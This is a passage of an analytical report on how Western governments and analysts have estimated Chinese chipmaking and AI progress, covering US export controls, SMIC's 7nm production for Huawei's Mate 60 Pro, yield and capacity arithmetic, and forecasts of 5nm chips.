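# How Western Governments and Analysts Have Judged Chinese Progress in Chips and AI

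## What is being estimated, by whom, and how an estimate can be checked

Large AI models run on specialised chips, and a country's stock of those chips limits how many models its companies can train and run. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted which of these chips Nvidia may sell to China. It has also worked with the Netherlands and Japan to keep China from buying the machines it would need to make its own. China's main alternative comes from Huawei, the telecoms and electronics firm that designs the Ascend line of AI chips, and SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation), the country's leading contract chipmaker.

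Whether the restrictions work depends on quantities that Chinese companies mostly keep to themselves. Western officials, think tanks and market analysts have tried to estimate them, often in public and sometimes with a number and a date. They have made claims definite enough to check on six questions: whether SMIC could make chips of an advanced grade called 7nm; when SMIC would reach the next grade, and when China would build the best chip-printing machines itself; how far Chinese AI models trailed American ones; what the Chinese company DeepSeek spent on its models, and what it copied; how many Nvidia chips smugglers brought in; and how many Ascend chips Huawei makes.

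### From wafer to computing power

A chip factory, or fab, uses light to print circuit patterns, layer by layer, on wafers, which are silicon discs usually 300 mm across. Older printing machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, while the newest use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which draws finer lines. Only the Dutch company ASML sells complete EUV machines. It has never delivered one to China, because the first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to block such sales.

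Advanced chips can still be made without EUV. TSMC was mass-producing 7nm chips without it by 2018, as the Washington think tank CSIS points out in *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*. But without EUV, a fab has to print its finest layers in several passes, which slows production and allows more errors. Whether China can make a given chip at all is therefore a separate question from whether it can make many of them cheaply, and people who argue about the first often have the second in mind.

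"7nm" is the name of a process node, a generation of chipmaking. Smaller numbers mean denser transistors, but the number no longer measures any one feature on the chip. Transistor density is a more reliable basis for comparison. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, puts SMIC's newest mass-production process, N+3, at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Its report calls N+3 a 7nm node in one place and a "5–7 nm equivalent" in another. Neither label is wrong, so a forecast about "5nm" is hard to score.

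After printing, the wafer becomes a few dozen to several hundred separate pieces of silicon, called dies. Yield is the share of them that work. Defects land more or less at random, so a large die is likelier to catch one, and in the simplest model the chance that a die of area A escapes is

Y = e^(−DA)

where D is the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI supposes that a Huawei phone processor of 137 mm² yields 70%. That implies about 0.0026 defects per square millimetre, and on a die of 800 mm², near the largest a fab can print, the same defect rate gives a yield of 12%. Run the formula on Huawei's AI chips and the 665 mm² dies of the Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, come out at about 18%. The 400 mm² dies of the 2026 model, the Ascend 950, come out at about 35%. (Designers can switch off a faulty block and sell the rest of the die, which the formula ignores, so usable yields run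 higher.) A yield figure quoted without a die size tells you very little.

A finished AI chip is a package containing one or more logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed them data. The dies and memory sit side by side on a slab of silicon wiring called an interposer. The word "chip" can mean either the die or the package, and this ambiguity can double a count. When Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced sales of six million Blackwell-generation chips in late 2025, he was counting the dies in three million packages.

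Here is how the pieces combine, with invented numbers. A fab gives 5,000 wafers a month to an AI chip. Each wafer holds 80 dies, 40% of them work, and each package needs two:

5,000 × 80 × 0.40 ÷ 2 = 80,000 chips a month, or 960,000 a year

At a yield of 30% the yearly total is 720,000, and at 50% it is 1.2 million. The number of wafers is also uncertain, because SMIC also makes Huawei's phone processors, including the 7nm one in the Mate 60 Pro of 2023, and outsiders have to guess how it divides its capacity. An analyst who assumes 4,000 wafers a month at a 30% yield gets 576,000 chips a year, while one who assumes 6,000 at 50% gets 1.44 million, two and a half times as many. Both sets of assumptions are plausible. If one package in five then fails in assembly, all these totals fall by a fifth.

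A second method uses Huawei's supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to estimate how many chips it can make. Epoch AI starts from the roughly 13 million HBM stacks that Chinese firms bought before American controls on them took effect, and assumes that 80% went to Huawei. It subtracts the stacks Huawei had used by the end of 2025, allows for packaging failures, and estimates that enough remain for 280,000 more 910Cs, at eight stacks each. Including smuggled memory raises the estimate to 430,000, though Epoch calls its smuggling figure "highly speculative". The method does not require guessing SMIC's yield, but it depends on the size of a stockpile that nobody outside China has counted.

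Because chips differ so much in power, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, which first shipped in 2022. The usual conversion divides a chip's rated speed on 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations a second. The Ascend 950DT is rated at about 1,000 trillion, so it counts as about half an H100. The choice of unit can greatly change a comparison. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia, but that those chips will have less than 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's. Because H100-equivalents are based on rated speed, they leave out memory, networking and software. Epoch AI's researchers think Huawei is further behind than the computing-power ratio indicates because its software is immature.

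### What the United States has restricted, and when

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the export controls. The main steps were these.

- May 2019: BIS put Huawei on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. Akin Gump's *Commerce Adds Huawei, Its Non-US Affiliates Worldwide and Others* (2019) counts 68 other companies in the same rule, most of them Huawei affiliates. Huawei went on designing chips and having foreign fabs make them, so a year later BIS extended its reach to chips that those fabs made to Huawei's designs with American equipment, as the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Addresses Huawei’s Efforts to Undermine Entity List* explains.
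- October 2022: The controls now covered China as a whole. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) set out licence requirements for the most powerful AI chips, and for equipment going to Chinese fabs that make advanced logic chips at 16nm or 14nm and below. Nvidia answered with the A800 and H800, which kept within the rules by linking to other chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).
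- October 2023: BIS dropped the link-speed test and added a limit on performance density, roughly computing power per unit of die area. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) describes the new limit as a guard against "future workarounds". It caught the A800 and H800. Nvidia then designed the much weaker H20.
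- December 2024: BIS restricted HBM for the first time, along with 24 types of chipmaking tool, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) records.
- April 2025: The government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence too. Nvidia (2025) took a charge of $4.5 billion on unsold stock and purchase commitments. The ban was short: in August BIS approved H20 sales again, with 15% of the proceeds going to the US government.
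- December 2025: President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers for a 25% surcharge, as Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) reported. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that the H20 is six times less powerful. BIS eased its licensing policy to match in January 2026. By mid-November Nvidia had stopped shipping, without giving a reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

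These dates matter for the estimates because an H800 in a Chinese data centre was bought lawfully if it arrived before the October 2023 rule took effect, and is probably contraband if it arrived later. Buyers also stock up when they expect a new rule, so China's output in one year can depend on parts it bought in an earlier one. The HBM stockpile is the clearest example of this.

### Who makes the estimates

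No one outside China sees the whole supply chain from wafer to data centre, and most of those who publish figures on it have some stake in the results.

| Assessor | What it can see | What it gains from a high or low number |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies | Intercepts, informants, satellite images, allied reporting | A high estimate guards against the charge of having missed something |
| BIS | Licence applications, company disclosures, enforcement cases | Low Chinese output suggests the controls work; high output supports a case for more of them |
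| Congressional committees | Testimony, company documents, briefings | High figures for smuggling or Chinese progress help them press for tighter rules |
| Think tanks | Public records, conversations with industry | Either direction, depending on the policy the author favours |
| Market analysts | Suppliers, equipment orders, company accounts | Clients pay for accuracy, but a surprising number draws more of them |
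| Teardown laboratories | The chip itself: die size, density, who made it | Little stake in totals, which a single chip cannot reveal |
| Rival companies | Their own sales, customers and lost bids | A strong China supports the case for letting them sell there |

A remark by Huang illustrates the last row. In September 2025 he said of China, "They're nanoseconds behind us," and concluded that Nvidia had to "go compete", according to a timeline by Space Daily. Nvidia was then trying to get its chips back into the Chinese market. The remark may have been sincere, but it served Nvidia's interests and didn't quantify the gap. Nvidia's sales figures, however, are among the best data available.

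BIS has the legal powers but still sees less than one might expect. The Congressional Research Service notes that BIS officials have had trouble inspecting licensed buyers inside China, and the bureau has not published its annual report on trade with China since 2022. Think tanks fill some of the gap with interviews, which are harder for readers to check. The CSIS paper relies on unnamed industry experts for the claim that Chinese toolmakers together could supply less than 10% of the types of advanced equipment a 7nm fab needs. The claim may well be right, but readers can't tell how many experts made it or whom they worked for.

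A teardown gives strong evidence on a narrow point. Someone buys the product, opens it and looks at the dies under a microscope. One teardown found that a 910C contained logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. That settles where those parts came from, but not how many more there are.

### When a claim counts as right or wrong

To score an assessment, one needs to know exactly what the speaker claimed, the quantity and date it referred to, and which later evidence bears on it. Without all of these, it is easy to judge a sound assessment wrong. In July 2026 the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler, who had given Congress a ceiling for Ascend output a year earlier, told it that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Four months later Nvidia disclosed that it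 had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in a single quarter. At $25,000 each, the average Hopper price that Huang's figures imply, that is nearly 100,000 chips.

The sales do not contradict Kessler's testimony, which covered shipments only up to the day he gave it. They came later, in the quarter that ran from late July to 25 October. His statement is also hard to disprove because he said "very small" without giving a number. The figure of 100,000 chips is uncertain too. Reuters reports revenue but no unit count, and if many of the chips were H20s, which used to sell for around $12,000, the total could be closer to 200,000.

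The later evidence is usually another estimate, built on its own assumptions. Nvidia is a rare case where we can see how large the errors can be. In the methodology for its dataset of chip sales, Epoch AI divides Nvidia's reported revenue by estimated prices and compares the results with the company's own totals up to October 2025. Epoch estimates 4.3 million Hopper chips, where Nvidia said 4 million, and 2.54 million Blackwells, where Nvidia said 3 million. Even a careful method using detailed quarterly accounts was therefore about 15% too low for Blackwell. A gap of that size between a forecast about Huawei and a later figure is not a reason to call the forecast a failure.

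The evidence for Huawei is weaker. The same dataset has no comparable accounts for the company, so it combines outside analysts' estimates of volume. If an analyst's forecast matches the dataset, the forecast may have been right, or the dataset may have drawn on that analyst's work. Agreement between several published figures is weak support when they share a source, as figures on Chinese chips often do. A teardown, a court record or a company's own sales disclosure should outweigh any number of such estimates.

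The intelligence agencies' own assessments are mostly classified, so outsiders can score only what officials chose to say. When an official gives Congress a figure, outsiders cannot know whether it is the middle of a secret range or the end that best suits the policy at the time. Nor can they credit an agency that foresaw a Chinese advance but kept quiet, or fault one that privately expected something much worse.

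## SMIC's 7nm chips and the Huawei Mate 60 Pro, 2020 to 2023

On 29 August 2023 Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a phone whose main processor SMIC had made at 7nm. American export rules had aimed to keep SMIC from going below 10nm, and much of Washington was surprised. Yet SMIC had publicly described a process of roughly this class in early 2020, and in 2022 a commercial laboratory had found a chip made with it. The phone raised the questions of whether SMIC could make such a chip at all, whether it could do so affordably, and how many it could make.

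### SMIC's plans in 2020

In March 2020 SMIC described a new process called N+1. It said N+1 would use 57% less power than its 14nm line, run 20% faster and make logic circuits up to 63% smaller, according to *SMIC Details Its N+1 Process Technology* (Shilov, 2020). SMIC avoided calling the process 7nm, and a spokesperson said it was aimed at low-cost chips. Co-chief executive Liang Mong-song said that N+1 was very similar to 7nm in power and stability but fell short in performance, according to CnTechPost (2020). The trade site eeNews Europe thought it closer to 10nm. SMIC said N+1 did not need an EUV machine.

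SMIC planned trial production for the end of 2020, and Shilov expected volume production in 2021 or 2022. In October 2020 the Chinese design firm Innosilicon announced that it had completed and tested a first chip on N+1. CnTechPost reasonably warned that a working laboratory sample is a long way from mass production, but the timetable turned out to be about right.

In October 2020, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese SMIC Tapes Out First N+1 ‘7 nm’ Chip* quoted Szeho Ng, an analyst at China Renaissance Securities, who wrongly expected SMIC's most advanced lines to "largely halt". Ng thought SMIC's stock of spare parts would last three to six months, and that the United States would probably refuse the licences SMIC needed to buy more.

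Washington blacklisted SMIC in December 2020, but the rule presumed denial of licences only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10nm and below, and hardly any chipmaking tool fits that description. Industry sources told CSIS that a fab moving from 14nm to the next node can sometimes reuse more than 90% of its equipment. Exporters made this argument in their applications, and the Commerce Department often approved them. Between November 2020 and April 2021 it granted 188 licences, worth nearly $42 billion, for sales to SMIC. Ng had said that SMIC's future depended mainly on the attitude of the US government, so the mistake was more in predicting what Washington would do than in judging SMIC's engineers.

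### The bitcoin miner

TechInsights, an Ottawa firm that takes electronics apart and sells its analysis, found the first N+1 chip in a bitcoin mining machine. In July 2022, its *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* reported that SMIC "appears to have used 7nm technology". A follow-up, *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment*, stated this without the "appears" and found many similarities with TSMC's 7nm technology.

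The website of MinerVa, the Chinese company behind the machine, displayed a 7nm chip and gave July 2021 as the start of mass production but did not name the manufacturer, according to Bloomberg's *China’s Top Chipmaker Makes Big Tech Advances Despite US Curbs* (2022).

There were good reasons to interpret the chip cautiously. A mining chip repeats one simple calculating circuit many times and needs little of the dense on-chip memory that a phone processor depends on. Memory cells are among the hardest parts of a chip to shrink. TechInsights wrote only that the chip "may be leading to a true 7nm process" with scaled memory, and described it as a low-volume product.

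Dan Hutcheson, the firm's vice chair and a veteran industry analyst, admitted he had been wrong. In *SEMICON West. SMIC’s 7nm Chips. EUV changing Fab Economics*, the 2022 newsletter where he discussed the find, he recounted how SMIC had worked on 7nm in 2018 and 2019 and announced it in early 2020. He had known about the programme and its dates, but wrote that "so many, including myself, didn't believe it was commercially feasible."

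### Printing lines finer than the light allows

Doubts about SMIC often came down to its lack of EUV machines. There is a real physical limit here. For a single exposure, the finest pattern a lithography machine can print follows from

half-pitch = k₁ × λ ÷ NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k₁ depends on technique and can't go below 0.25. The best DUV machines use 193 nm light and, with a film of water between lens and wafer, reach an NA of 1.35. Their smallest possible half-pitch is therefore about 36 nm, which puts lines about 72 nm apart, though in practice fabs space them slightly farther apart. In TSMC's 7nm process, the finest wires are around 40 nm apart and the finest parts of the transistors are around 30 nm apart.

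Fabs get past the limit with multiple patterning. In one common version, the machine prints lines at a spacing it can manage, say 80 nm. The fab coats the lines with a thin film, etches the film away everywhere except on their side walls, and then removes the lines themselves. This leaves two thin walls in place of each line, which halves the spacing to 40 nm. Repeating the process brings it to 20 nm. Further exposures cut these long walls into the separate pieces that a circuit needs. EIS (2022) pointed out in *SMIC shipping 7nm ICs* that TSMC's first 7nm chips relied on quadruple patterning.

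Each round of patterning adds coating, etching, cleaning and inspection steps, and the patterns from separate exposures have to line up to within a few nanometres. In *Can China Make 5nm Chips?*, Lapedus quotes the consultant Sam Wang, who estimates yields on SMIC's 7nm-class process at 46% for a Huawei phone processor and 25% for a large AI chip.

The work still fits on a modest number of machines. The consultancy SemiAnalysis, in a report by Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, put SMIC's process at just over 60 lithography layers, about 40 of them critical. It assumed, cautiously, that 60 layers needed the best DUV tools and that each tool could expose 165 wafer layers an hour, half of what ASML advertises. SMIC's first 7nm fab was to have 15 such tools. If they ran every hour of a 30-day month:

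15 × 165 × 720 ÷ 60 ≈ 30,000 wafers a month

The report's capacity estimate does not account for maintenance downtime, so it is less conservative than its inputs. Even half that capacity would be a serious production line.

It matters which DUV machines a fab has, and Hutcheson later complained that people wrongly "believe all DUV systems are the same". According to Patel and colleagues, TSMC had used ASML's NXT:1980i to raise its 7nm output above 100,000 wafers a month, and SMIC could still import that family of tools in September 2023. By 2020 it was publicly known that 7nm chips could be made without EUV, because TSMC had been selling them for two years, but it was uncertain how well SMIC would do it.

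### Taking the phone apart

Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, was visiting China when the Mate 60 Pro came out. Her department ran the export controls that the phone seemed to flout, and ChinaTalk's *Huawei’s Breakthrough* (2023) agreed with the commentator Bill Bishop that the launch was an "orchestrated snub". According to Toh's *US says it has no evidence that Huawei can make advanced smartphones*, analysts at Eurasia Group thought it more likely that Huawei wanted to launch before the iPhone 15. Huawei would not discuss the chip, so outsiders had to look inside the phone.

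TechInsights had a Mate 60 Pro in Ottawa less than a week after the phone went on sale. In *Huawei Strikes Back*, Hutcheson describes the team stripping away the epoxy around the processor to expose the die. According to the TechInsights announcement, the die, which Huawei calls the Kirin 9000s, measured 107 mm², compared with 105 mm² for the Kirin 9000, which TSMC had made for Huawei before American rules cut off Huawei's supply in 2020.

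TechInsights identified SMIC as the manufacturer from the detail on the die. Each manufacturer shapes and layers its structures in its own way, and TechInsights had already studied SMIC's in the bitcoin miner. The die's size alone proved very little, because Huawei had stockpiled TSMC chips before the cut-off, and a die with nearly the same size and name could have been relabelled old stock.

The team identified the node by measuring how tightly the chip's parts were packed. In a modern transistor, current runs through a thin upright fin of silicon, and a gate that straddles the fin switches the current on and off. Gate pitch is the distance from one gate to the next, fin pitch is the distance between fins, and metal pitch is the spacing of the lowest wires, which connect the transistors. Together these distances largely determine how many transistors fit in a square millimetre. The Kirin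 9000s was denser than SMIC's 14nm process but less dense than the 5nm processes TechInsights had seen elsewhere, so the team concluded that it was 7nm. The standard building blocks of its circuit were also shorter and smaller than those in the miner chip, so the team assigned the phone chip to a second-generation process, N+2.

The phone chip was much harder to make than the mining chip. It puts the processor, graphics and 5G modem on one die, and TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis* calls N+2 the most advanced non-EUV process from a Chinese foundry that the company had found in commercial use for a full system-on-chip. This answered the doubt TechInsights had raised about memory a year earlier. CSIS notes that SMIC had been working on N+2 since at least early 2020, so much of the development was already done when the October 2022 controls were introduced.

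Hutcheson now wrote that he was surprised by "the legions of people" who had thought 7nm without EUV impossible or uneconomic. "It's absolutely possible!" he added. Fourteen months earlier, he had thought it uneconomic himself.

### What the chips cost to make

Published estimates of SMIC's yield on the phone chip range from 10% to 80%. Patel and colleagues called the 10% figure, which some commentators were repeating, "nonsense". Their Chinese sources put SMIC's defect density at about 0.14 per square centimetre. They also noted that the structures looked clean in TechInsights' images and that performance varied little between phones, whereas a fab with poor yields often has to pass weaker chips. They admitted that this evidence was not conclusive. Industry sources told CSIS that the yield was about 50%, against 76% for TSMC's early 7nm production in 2017. In February 2024 the Financial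 Times reported a yield below a third of TSMC's, according to Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei*. Engineers who spoke to Asia Times put SMIC's yield at about 50%.

Some of these estimates differ less than they appear to. The simple yield formula gives a yield of 86% for a 1.07 cm² die at 0.14 defects per square centimetre. That figure includes every die without a fatal flaw, even those that run too slowly or use too much power. Patel and colleagues said that this second kind of loss was more important, and that its size was unknown. If about 58% of the unflawed dies met Huawei's standard, the overall yield would be 50%, and CSIS's sources and Patel and colleagues' sources would both be right.

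Errors can also offset each other, so that two analysts agree on output despite very different assumptions. In an estimate that TrendForce relayed in September 2023, the analyst Andrew Lu assumed an 80% yield on a 169 mm² die, which was much larger than the actual die. Lu's estimate of 144,000 wafers for 40 million phones works out to 278 good chips per wafer. CSIS's figures of 550 dies per wafer and a 50% yield give 275.

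Huawei could afford a low yield on a phone as expensive as the Mate 60 Pro, particularly with state support. CSIS assumes a price of $10,000 for a 7nm wafer, based on what Apple paid TSMC. At 275 good chips per wafer, each chip costs $36. If the more pessimistic reports are combined, with a yield of 30% and a price 45% above TSMC's (the middle of the Financial Times's range), each chip costs about $88 before packaging and testing. The phone's starting price was 6,999 yuan, or about $959.

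These costs help explain why good analysts thought the process was unworkable as a business. A foundry with such high costs would lose customers to TSMC in open competition. But Huawei could no longer buy from TSMC, so without an expensive 7nm chip it would have had no 5G phone.

### Raimondo's "at scale"

On 19 September 2023, three weeks after the launch, Raimondo appeared before the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology to discuss subsidies for American chip factories. Representative Darrell Issa said that China had "bushwhacked" her and asked what she could do about Chinese patents. She replied that the phone's announcement had upset her, and that the only good news, if there was any, was that "we don't have any evidence that they can manufacture seven nanometer at scale" (*Chips on the Table*, official transcript, 2024).

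Raimondo was describing the evidence her government had, and did not say that China couldn't make advanced chips at scale. The Washington Examiner's headline, *‘Upset’ Raimondo reassures Congress that China cannot build advanced chips ‘at scale’* (2023), presented that lack of evidence as a finding. Raimondo also gave no number for "at scale". Later in the hearing, in an answer about American dependence on Taiwan, she said that AI "consumes massive numbers of chips", so enough output for a phone maker might be far too little for AI.

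There was some evidence against her, but none of it was hard evidence. A week earlier Patel and colleagues had published their capacity estimate and called N+2 "a real high volume production process technology", based on rumours, equipment counts and images. In the autumn an industry source told CSIS that SMIC was using roughly a third of its 35,000 advanced wafers a month for 7nm chips. At 275 working chips per wafer, that is about 3.2 million chips a month. An official who wanted documents or satellite images could fairly have said she had seen none.

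Phone sales are a better test:

| Period | What Huawei sold | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First six weeks | 1.6 million Mate 60 phones | Counterpoint Research |
| August to December 2023 | 6.2 million of the Mate 60 series, in China | TechInsights |
| April to June 2024 | 11.6 million phones of all kinds, up 49% on a year earlier | TechInsights |
| 2024 | 48.92 million phones of all kinds | Canalys |

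The six-week figure appears on a Counterpoint Research page. The financial news site Futunn reports the TechInsights count for 2023, and TechInsights' *Huawei Delivered Record-High Smartphone Revenue and ASP in Q2 2024* gives the mid-2024 figure. Counterpoint Research's *Huawei says its AI phone has 'emotions' trained by DeepSeek* (2025) gives the total for 2024.

On these figures, Raimondo's doubt looks reasonable until the end of 2023. At CSIS's yield, 6.2 million phones needed about 22,500 wafers, or 4,500 a month. Huawei had told the industry to expect around 20 million phones with the new chip that year, and even allowing for other models, it must have fallen well short. TechInsights attributed the growth in 2024 partly to "eased supply constraints", so chips had been scarce.

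By the end of 2024 the reassurance no longer held. If nearly all of that year's 48.92 million Huawei phones had SMIC's 7nm chips, as CSIS's sources had expected, and the dies were of similar size, the chips took close to 15,000 wafers a month. Some cheaper models probably used other processors, which would lower the figure. Even 15,000 wafers is a small fraction of TSMC's 100,000, and the phone total fell short of the 60 million forecast for the year. But tens of millions of phones is production at scale in any ordinary sense, and SMIC was also making Huawei's AI chips on its 7nm lines.

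The Commerce Department continued to doubt that SMIC could make 7nm chips in volume. In December 2023 Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary for export administration, told Congress that "neither the performance nor yields may match the market of the device", according to Tom's Hardware's *US officials doubt China's SMIC foundry can produce enough 7nm chips*. The following March Under Secretary Alan Estevez again described the process as "low-yield", the South China Morning Post reported. They were probably right that SMIC's yields trailed TSMC's. But they were wrong to infer that low yield would keep output low, because SMIC could make up for the waste by running more wafers and had someone willing to pay for them.

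Raimondo's tone varied with her purpose. On 4 October 2023 she told a Senate hearing that the phone was "incredibly disturbing" and that she needed "different tools" to enforce the controls (Lim, 2023, *Why U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is calling Huawei's new phone*). In December she called the chip "deeply concerning" and promised the "strongest action possible" (Xie, 2023, *US Commerce Secretary Vows 'Strongest Action' on Huawei Chip Issue*). By April 2024 she was playing the chip down, and in a television interview she treated its lag behind American chips as a sign of the administration's success (Hawkins and Diaz, 2024, *Huawei's 7-nanometer chip breakthrough is 'years behind what we have'*). "The export controls are working because that chip is not nearly as good," she said, in the fuller wording that Quartz printed.

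Huawei's chip was indeed behind those of Apple and Samsung, by two to two and a half generations in Hutcheson's estimate. But the phrase "what we have in the United States" was imprecise, since Raimondo had told the House in September that no leading-edge chips were then made in America. The gap also doesn't show that the controls were working, because SMIC was behind TSMC before there were any controls, and they had failed to stop it short of 7nm as intended.

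### Whether Washington had been warned

One reading is that American intelligence missed SMIC's progress. Eight days after the launch, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, declined to comment until the government knew more about the chip's "character and composition". Republican members of Congress wrote that they were "extremely troubled and perplexed". CSIS was surprised that so many leaders were surprised, and thought such statements gave little sign that they were getting good intelligence on SMIC. It acknowledged that intelligence agencies might know more than officials would say in public.

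The other reading is that the warning was public and policymakers discounted it. In 2020 SMIC announced N+1 and told analysts that much of its 14nm equipment could make more advanced chips. TechInsights found the miner chip in 2022. When Bloomberg asked the Commerce Department about that finding, a spokesperson replied that the administration would work with allies to "remain generations ahead of competitors". By July 2023, according to CSIS, Chinese executives were openly discussing Huawei's coming return to 5G with a 7nm SMIC chip. That same month Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi (2023), who led the House committee on competition with China, asked Raimondo for tighter controls in a letter that dealt with imported AI chips and cloud computing and did not mention SMIC.

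The second reading fits the public evidence better, although the government did not ignore the miner chip. ChinaTalk credits the news with helping to push through the October 2022 controls. But those controls came late, and the allies took most of another year to follow. Japan's rules on equipment took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September. In the meantime, SMIC could buy most of what it needed abroad. China's imports of chipmaking machines in June and July rose from $2.9 billion in 2022 to $5.0 billion in 2023.

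Officials and analysts seem to have been wrong to treat the miner chip as the best SMIC could do. TechInsights had called it a possible step towards a full 7nm process, and SMIC had already named its next process, N+2. Nobody outside the company knew when N+2 would be ready for a phone, but its arrival should not have been a shock.

### How much the chip mattered

Five days before Raimondo's House testimony, Senator Marco Rubio wrote to her that the phone showed the "woeful inadequacy" of the administration's approach and urged her to rescind the export licences of Huawei's suppliers (Rubio 2023). Patel and colleagues called the chip "scary" and said the controls had failed.

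Others thought the alarm overdone. Doug O'Laughlin, a semiconductor analyst, told ChinaTalk that anyone could get a PhD to build a 2nm chip "atom by atom", meaning that one impressive sample proves little about an industry. ChinaTalk doubted that Huawei would launch a flagship phone just to sell a few thousand at a loss, and sales soon supported that view. In February 2024 Douglas Fuller, an academic who studies China's chip industry, still asked whether SMIC's advanced chips might be "just a demonstration" for the Chinese government. By then Huawei had shipped more than six million Mate 60s, more than a demonstration would need, though Fuller's point about cost was sound.

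The technology analyst Ben Thompson accepted that the chip was real but thought it might harm China. SMIC had reached 7nm with foreign machines, he argued, and could not get far beyond 5nm with them. To go further, China would have to learn to build its own lithography equipment, starting with types that had been around since about the turn of the century. On this view the Mate 60 was a "short-term propaganda victory" that could tempt China's leaders to put off that long, dull work. Phone sales can't settle the argument, because it is about how those leaders would spend their money.

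CSIS took a middle position. It judged that the phone itself was no great security problem, but thought that what it revealed about SMIC certainly was, since the same production lines could make AI chips and supply the Chinese military. It also warned that SMIC's progress despite the controls showed only that they had not achieved all their aims, and did not support the conclusion, drawn by both Chinese state media and some American critics, that they had not held SMIC back. A year later Huawei's next flagship phone still used a 7nm chip, although Tom's Hardware's *Huawei sticks to 7nm for latest processor as China's chip advancements stall* notes that TechInsights had expected one at 5nm.

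## Forecasts of 5nm chips and Chinese EUV machines, 2023 to 2026

TechInsights and others expected SMIC to produce 5nm chips. After the Mate 60 Pro embarrassed people who had doubted SMIC, many forecasts over the next two years overestimated the company's progress. Analysts and reporters said SMIC had reached 5nm before anyone had found a chip made on that node. Forecasts of a Chinese EUV machine are harder to score because no outsider has examined one and forecasters define success differently.

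### The Mate 70

In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that SMIC would make 5nm processors for Huawei's phones "as early as this year". SMIC planned to use American and Dutch machines it already owned, according to Tech Wire Asia's *SMIC and Huawei are breaking barriers with 5nm chips despite US sanctions*. One sceptical news item, *Huawei reportedly set to produce 5nm smartphone chips* (2024), suggested that the anonymous sources had an interest in how capable Chinese chipmaking looked. Less than a week later, the title of a briefing, *China’s 5nm chip capability deepens Western concern* (2024), referred to the plan as a capability.

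The forecast was easy to test because, as PhoneArena's *Development of SMIC's 5nm AP for Huawei's Mate 70* (2024) pointed out, any 5nm chips SMIC managed to make in 2024 should appear in that year's Mate 70 phones. The chip was rumoured to be called the Kirin 9100. *Huawei's new Mate 70 phone shows its chip advances are stalling* (Savov and Wu, 2024) reported that TechInsights opened a Mate 70 Pro+ in December and found a Kirin 9020, which SMIC had made on N+2, the same 7nm process as the year before. Its die was 15% larger than its predecessor's. Alexandra Noguera, a circuit analyst at TechInsights, thought it would run slower and use more power than a 2019 processor from TSMC's first EUV line. A month earlier, Bloomberg had reported that Huawei was unlikely to get past 7nm until at least 2026, which proved one of the better forecasts of the period.

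A teardown shows what Huawei sold, which may not be the best that SMIC could make. In mid-2025 Lapedus quoted a research note in which Krish Sankar, an analyst at TD Cowen, described SMIC's "5.5nm" process as "believed to still be in a pilot test line", with yields below 20%. The Financial Times's sources may have been describing an early version of that line. If so, they were right that the process existed but expected Huawei to be able to use it too soon. Sankar put SMIC's 7nm yields at 60% to 70% by mid-2025, up from less than 40% in late 2023. Even allowing for smaller dies, switching to the new process would have cut the number of working chips Huawei got from each wafer by well over half, at a time when it was short of chips.

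### The Kirin X90 and the 2031 projection

In May 2025 Huawei launched a folding laptop, the MateBook Fold, with a Kirin X90 processor. Huawei did not disclose how SMIC had made the chip. Reports from China said it was a 5nm chip, and Western sites repeated the claim, including PhoneArena in *China's SMIC may have used older lithography gear*.

On 2 June 2025, Hutcheson (2025) took the story as fact in *The Chip Insider*, under the headline "Huawei announces 5nm". He wrote that the chip had come a quarter earlier than he had predicted in 2023. He calculated that Huawei would catch up with the West by 2031 if it kept up a "7-quarter cadence".

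The seven quarters seem to be the gap between the Mate 60 Pro, in the third quarter of 2023, and the laptop, in the second quarter of 2025. One interval is weak evidence for a six-year projection, and Hutcheson's colleagues had not yet reported on the laptop's chip. He asked how closely Huawei's 5nm would match Western 5nm, but he did not ask whether the chip was 5nm.

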